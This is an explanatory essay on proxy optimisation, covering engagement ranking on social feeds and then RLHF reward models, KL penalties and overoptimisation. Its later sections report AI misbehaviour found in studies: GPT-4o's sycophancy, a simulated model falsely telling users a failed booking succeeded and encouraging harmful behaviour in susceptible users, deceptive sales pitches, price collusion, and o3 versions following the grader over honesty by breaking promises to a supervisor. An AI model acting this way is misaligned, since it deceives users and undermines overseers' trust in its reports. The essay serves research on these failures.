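Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that people's clicks reveal their preferences. Economists often trust choices over statements, with some reason, since people may tell a researcher what they think they ought to want. Long-run evidence supports part of this reply. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users stayed less active throughout. In Twitter's test, which began in 2016, users with these feeds saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

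People sometimes click on things they later wish they had ignored. If this lack of self-control is common, a feed tuned to clicks should gain activity at first and lose some of it later. Two experiments found this pattern. Facebook removed several quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group.

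In both cases, a test lasting a few weeks would have led the company to choose the wrong ranking, given its own goals. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it.

Long-run activity is a better guide than clicks, but it is still a proxy. Someone who values a service and someone who cannot break a habit may both return every day for years. Even the settings people choose are a doubtful guide to their preferences. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Preferences presumably had not changed that much, so most people must have kept the default.

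### The Los Angeles verdict

A jury considered the difference between value and habit in 2026. A 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube, saying that features such as recommendation algorithms and autoplay had made their services almost impossible for her to stop using as a child and had damaged her mental health. In March the jury found both companies negligent in the design of their platforms, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. The damages totalled $6 million.

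Her lawyers used Meta's own measurements as evidence. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), one document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. A team judged by how many users return would count that return rate as a success.

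The verdict concerns the design as a whole, so it does not establish how much harm came from ranking and how much from autoplay or notifications. Both companies deny that their services are addictive. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). More than 1,500 similar cases were pending when the jury decided this one.

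### Ranking by survey answers

A platform can ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers for everyone else, and add that prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop did something like this. When Facebook tried it on political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. A later model that predicted which posts users would dismiss or dislike cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent and raised the share of posts that users considered worth their time.

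The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explains about 4 per cent of the variation. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Many people say that a post was worth their time, so asking this hardly separates good posts from adequate ones. A platform can also try different questions until one gives the answers it wants. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

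### Bridging

Bridging means promoting posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose that 80 per cent of one party and 10 per cent of the other would approve of post A, while 40 per cent of each would approve of post B. If the parties are equal in size, A has the higher average approval, at 45 per cent against 40. Ranking posts by their approval in the party that likes them less puts B first, at 40 per cent against 10. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments supported by politically diverse users tended to be more respectful and helpful than those popular with only one side.

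Three of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested used some form of bridging. The version with the clearest effect promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and demoted insults and moral outrage. It reduced the hostility index by 0.042 standard deviations. A version that only promoted posts with the good qualities had no significant effect, but the two results were too close to show that demotion made the difference. The version that promoted posts likely to interest both parties also had no significant effect on hostility.

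Adding posts from a balanced list of news sources reduced hostility by 0.044, about as much as the best bridging method. But users in that group reported worse experiences on the platforms, as did those whose feeds challenged political stereotypes. A platform that judged these rankings only by user satisfaction would reject the balanced news ranking, one of the two that clearly reduced hostility.

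### Limits on weights

Capping or removing a weight is simpler, because the platform does not have to measure anything new. Facebook once gave live video up to 600 times the usual weight, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. It cut the maximum to 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That year it also stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

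Limiting individual weights may not be enough if the total score has no maximum. Facebook used to demote harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that some scored as much as a billion, so they could reach the top of the feed even after being halved. A cap on the total score would have made the penalty work.

Whether a platform adopts any of these remedies depends partly on what it would lose by doing so. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. On those figures, X could have reduced hostility between its users while increasing use, whereas Facebook would have had to accept slightly less use.

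## Language models trained on approval and sales

A social feed can only choose among posts people have already written, whereas a language model writes the text itself. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text. This teaches it to write fluently, but not to write what anyone wants, so they then score its answers and train it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Some scores come from fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. Qualities such as the usefulness of a summary can't be checked by a rule, so developers ask people to judge a sample of answers and train a second model to predict their judgements.

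### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an early version that OpenAI built on its GPT-2 model. Labellers read an excerpt from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the best one. In one task that meant the happiest continuation, and in another the most vividly descriptive. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a labeller chooses the first answer is then

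e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If one answer scores 1 and the other three score 0, the reward model predicts that labellers will pick the higher-scoring answer 48 per cent of the time.

GPT-2 then generated two million continuations, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. When training used 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time, and its descriptive ones 86 per cent of the time.

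The method uses the labellers' choices as a proxy for quality, and the reward model's scores as a proxy for those choices. Neither proxy is exact. When two of the researchers judged the same four answers, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time. A researcher and a hired labeller agreed about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. In two million attempts, the language model also had many chances to find answers that the reward model scored too highly, much as Dantzig's program searched the whole food table and found the vinegar.

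### A controller for the penalty

In one test, the researchers used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward and let GPT-2 change without restraint. It wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the new model writes a given answer, ρ is the probability that the original model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points.

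The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model is from the original. It is the average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's answers, in units called nats. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the new model is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the original. For an answer of 24 tokens (words or parts of words), this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the researchers therefore used a feedback controller to adjust β until the distance matched a target:

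e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured distance is 11 and β is 0.1. The error is 0.1, so β rises by 1 per cent to 0.101. If the distance were 15 nats, the error would be 0.5, but the limit would reduce it to 0.2 and β would rise to 0.102. β can change by at most 2 per cent per step, so it takes at least about 35 steps to double.

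Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller. But each update starts from the previous value of β, so the errors add up as they do in the heater's integral term, and β can settle only when the distance equals the target. The accumulated penalty can also become too strong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, a 2023 paper, reports a run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to drop halfway through training. The model had moved so far from the original that the penalty outweighed everything else.

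### What the penalty leaves uncorrected

The controller sets how far the model moves but not the direction. Within that distance, training still favours whatever the reward model scores highest, even when the high score comes from a mistake by the reward model or the labellers.

Ziegler and colleagues found such a mistake when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, this time with a fixed β. They had told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries, but had not told them to mark down copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time for news and 71 per cent for Reddit. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84 per cent of the time for news and 96 per cent for Reddit.

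Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each kind and found 29 accurate news summaries and 26 accurate Reddit ones, compared with 6 of each from the original model. They suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model predicted the labellers' judgement well, but that judgement was flawed.

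A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model went on writing natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller the power to stop a run.

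### How far is too far?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves further from its starting point. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models as proxy rewards in training.

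They tested reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Both rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the results are:

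| Answers to choose from | Distance, in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is therefore worse than the one with the highest score out of ten, though still better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

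Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Making the language model larger barely changed the distance at which the true reward peaked. Normally distributed noise alone cannot explain why the true reward fell after the peak, because such noise would only slow its rise.

The penalty raised the proxy score that a model reached at a given distance, but not the true reward. Its effect was like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The experiment also compares one model with another, so the curves show the general shape of the problem but not the distance at which people would start to object.

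*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Developers would need such a law to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

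### When a small change in behaviour is dangerous

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why a penalty on changed actions can fail. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that behaviour. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars maximise average traffic speed by blocking the slip roads onto a motorway, which keeps the motorway clear but leaves drivers on the slip roads waiting indefinitely.

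They also tested a simulated insulin controller with a proxy that gave priority to cutting the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each moment looks almost the same as the original from one dose to the next, but the shortfall accumulates and glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised changes in how often the controller reached each combination of circumstances and dose, the same frequencies that make up the polytope of policies. Higher scores in the table mean better health:

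| Controller | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Original | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on changed doses | −73.4 |
| Proxy with new penalty | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The KL penalty prevented a disaster but produced no improvement. In the traffic simulation, however, it did better than the original behaviour, so penalising actions can work even over many steps.

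The new penalty also replaces KL with a measure called χ² (chi-squared). To calculate it, take each thing the new system does, work out how many times as often it does this as the original did, average these ratios over the new system's behaviour and subtract 1. Behaviour that has become 1,000 times as common counts as about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the χ² average, so χ² discourages extreme changes much more strongly. If c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the original behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

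true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose that c is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. To use this guarantee, a developer has to measure the true reward often enough to estimate c, but only under ordinary behaviour, which is easier than anticipating what a trained system will do.

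For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising frequencies, and the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. Training without a penalty reduced the original model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. These results use the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. The distinction between actions and frequencies should matter more for agents, which carry out long tasks with many actions.

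Other researchers have looked for alternatives to the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward itself, because training with a penalty still maximises a faulty reward, only within a smaller area. It also notes that some recent large-scale training has dropped the penalty, partly because better reasoning may require moving far from the original model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) agrees that the penalty restricts what a model can learn, and cites studies in which combining several reward models reduced the problem.

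*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a method that favours solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward. It consistently beat the KL penalty, most clearly when the reward model was weak. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty still raised the share of the largest model's answers that beat reference answers from 26.3 to 52.8 per cent, as judged by another language model.

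### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 500 million weekly users when an update to its GPT-4o model made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

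The company gives no weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.79 and the flattering one 0.69. At 50 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The order changes at 40 per cent, so several small changes that each seem harmless could together reverse it.

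OpenAI's usual tests of knowledge, skill and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The safety tests mainly concerned harm by malicious users. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

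The trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of evidence had just been added to the training. The Turkish oxygen trial had the same weakness.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

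In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a proxy, like long-run activity on a social network. In May it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, and treat problems of honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Blocking launches on qualitative evidence is the most important of these changes, because under that rule the testers' warning would have counted.

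OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and the company describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

### When a few users reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had isolated that effect in simulation some months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

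In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from travelling. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage it. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

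At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. If 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 only of good advice, a model that gives everyone good advice gets 980 approvals. One that gives each group what it approves of gets 1,000, so maximising approval requires treating the two groups differently.

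This is hard to detect from averages. If a model moved 20 nats from the original in conversations with the susceptible 2 per cent of users and not at all with anyone else, its average distance would be 0.4 nats, and a controller like the one for GPT-2 would hardly respond. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either, as the trained model scored the same as the original when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

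Two remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely changed the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model could still learn subtler ways of discouraging users.

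The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the result also held without such direct descriptions. No real people took part, so the results do not show how often real feedback would have this effect. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not make the harm significantly worse than training over one or two, apparently because the method became unstable.

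### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In the booking task, false confirmations would eventually annoy the customers whose ratings the developer wanted. But a seller may have less reason to care whether a pitch misleads the buyer if it wins the sale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, and were instructed to stay truthful.

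For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. In the simpler method, the model then trained on the version that most of them preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its original version in 50.5 per cent of sales contests, 53.0 per cent of election contests and 57.5 per cent of social media contests. For Llama, the figures were 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 per cent. Another language model checked the messages for harmful content:

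| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour (social media) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

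One misleading pitch described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, which was the largest change. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for attention does not always make posts less accurate.

El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look more regular than it was, because it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales from one training method with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from another. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than the original. The 14.0 per cent rise came from training with text feedback, where deceptive pitches increased from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of the total, or about three more in every thousand.

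Deception also explains little of the gain in sales. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, this would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained with text feedback. A seller could probably discard the misleading pitches and keep most of the benefit. In Qwen's social media posts, the extra disinformation could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained, so removing it might lose more of the gain. These estimates depend on the automated check, which agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 sales pitches and the same share of social media posts.

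El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again. On average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That test did not measure whether buyers would have objected to false claims after discovering them.

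Some developers already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's own service, OpenAI blocked the attempt. They found no comparable restriction on training for the sales or social media tasks.

### Agents that bargain and set prices

Companies can also give a model a financial goal and let it act on their behalf. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested and trained language models as bargaining agents in simulated deals and found strategic deception. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews similar work and reports that agents on simulated markets repeatedly behaved worse when honesty conflicted with profit. It proposes that the marketplace penalise dishonest agents through their reputations, which would change the financial incentives instead of relying on each seller to train an honest model.

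Agents that set prices may harm customers without deceiving anyone. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) had two agents set competing prices and repeatedly rewrote their instructions to increase profit. Their prices became steadier, they shared profits more evenly, and each came closer to the profit it would earn under a monopoly. Their total profit did not change significantly, so it is not clear that the rewritten instructions made customers worse off.

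### Following the grader

In all of these experiments, training rewarded particular kinds of answer. A model could instead learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader (the program that scores its answers) rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a model that does what the developer wants, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

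To separate them, the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One set stated that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then received a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

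They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say grader rewards finishing | Documents say grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. If it had followed the leadership, it would have broken the promise more often in the second case than in the first. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

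Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested two more versions from the same training run. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the grader's influence grew as training went on, though the trend was clear on only two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two. The balance between users and the leadership changed much less, which suggests that later versions were not simply better at absorbing the documents.

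Reward-seeking also varied between models. On a programming-style test, reversing the grader's stated preference shifted the choices of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points, but those of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by only 2. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, the shifts were 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and 15 for Kimi K2.5.

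The o3 versions in the study had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released. But safety training also relies on a grader. If developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it may learn to keep promises in general, or only where it detects that a grader rewards honesty. More examples may not separate these outcomes, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well on every example.
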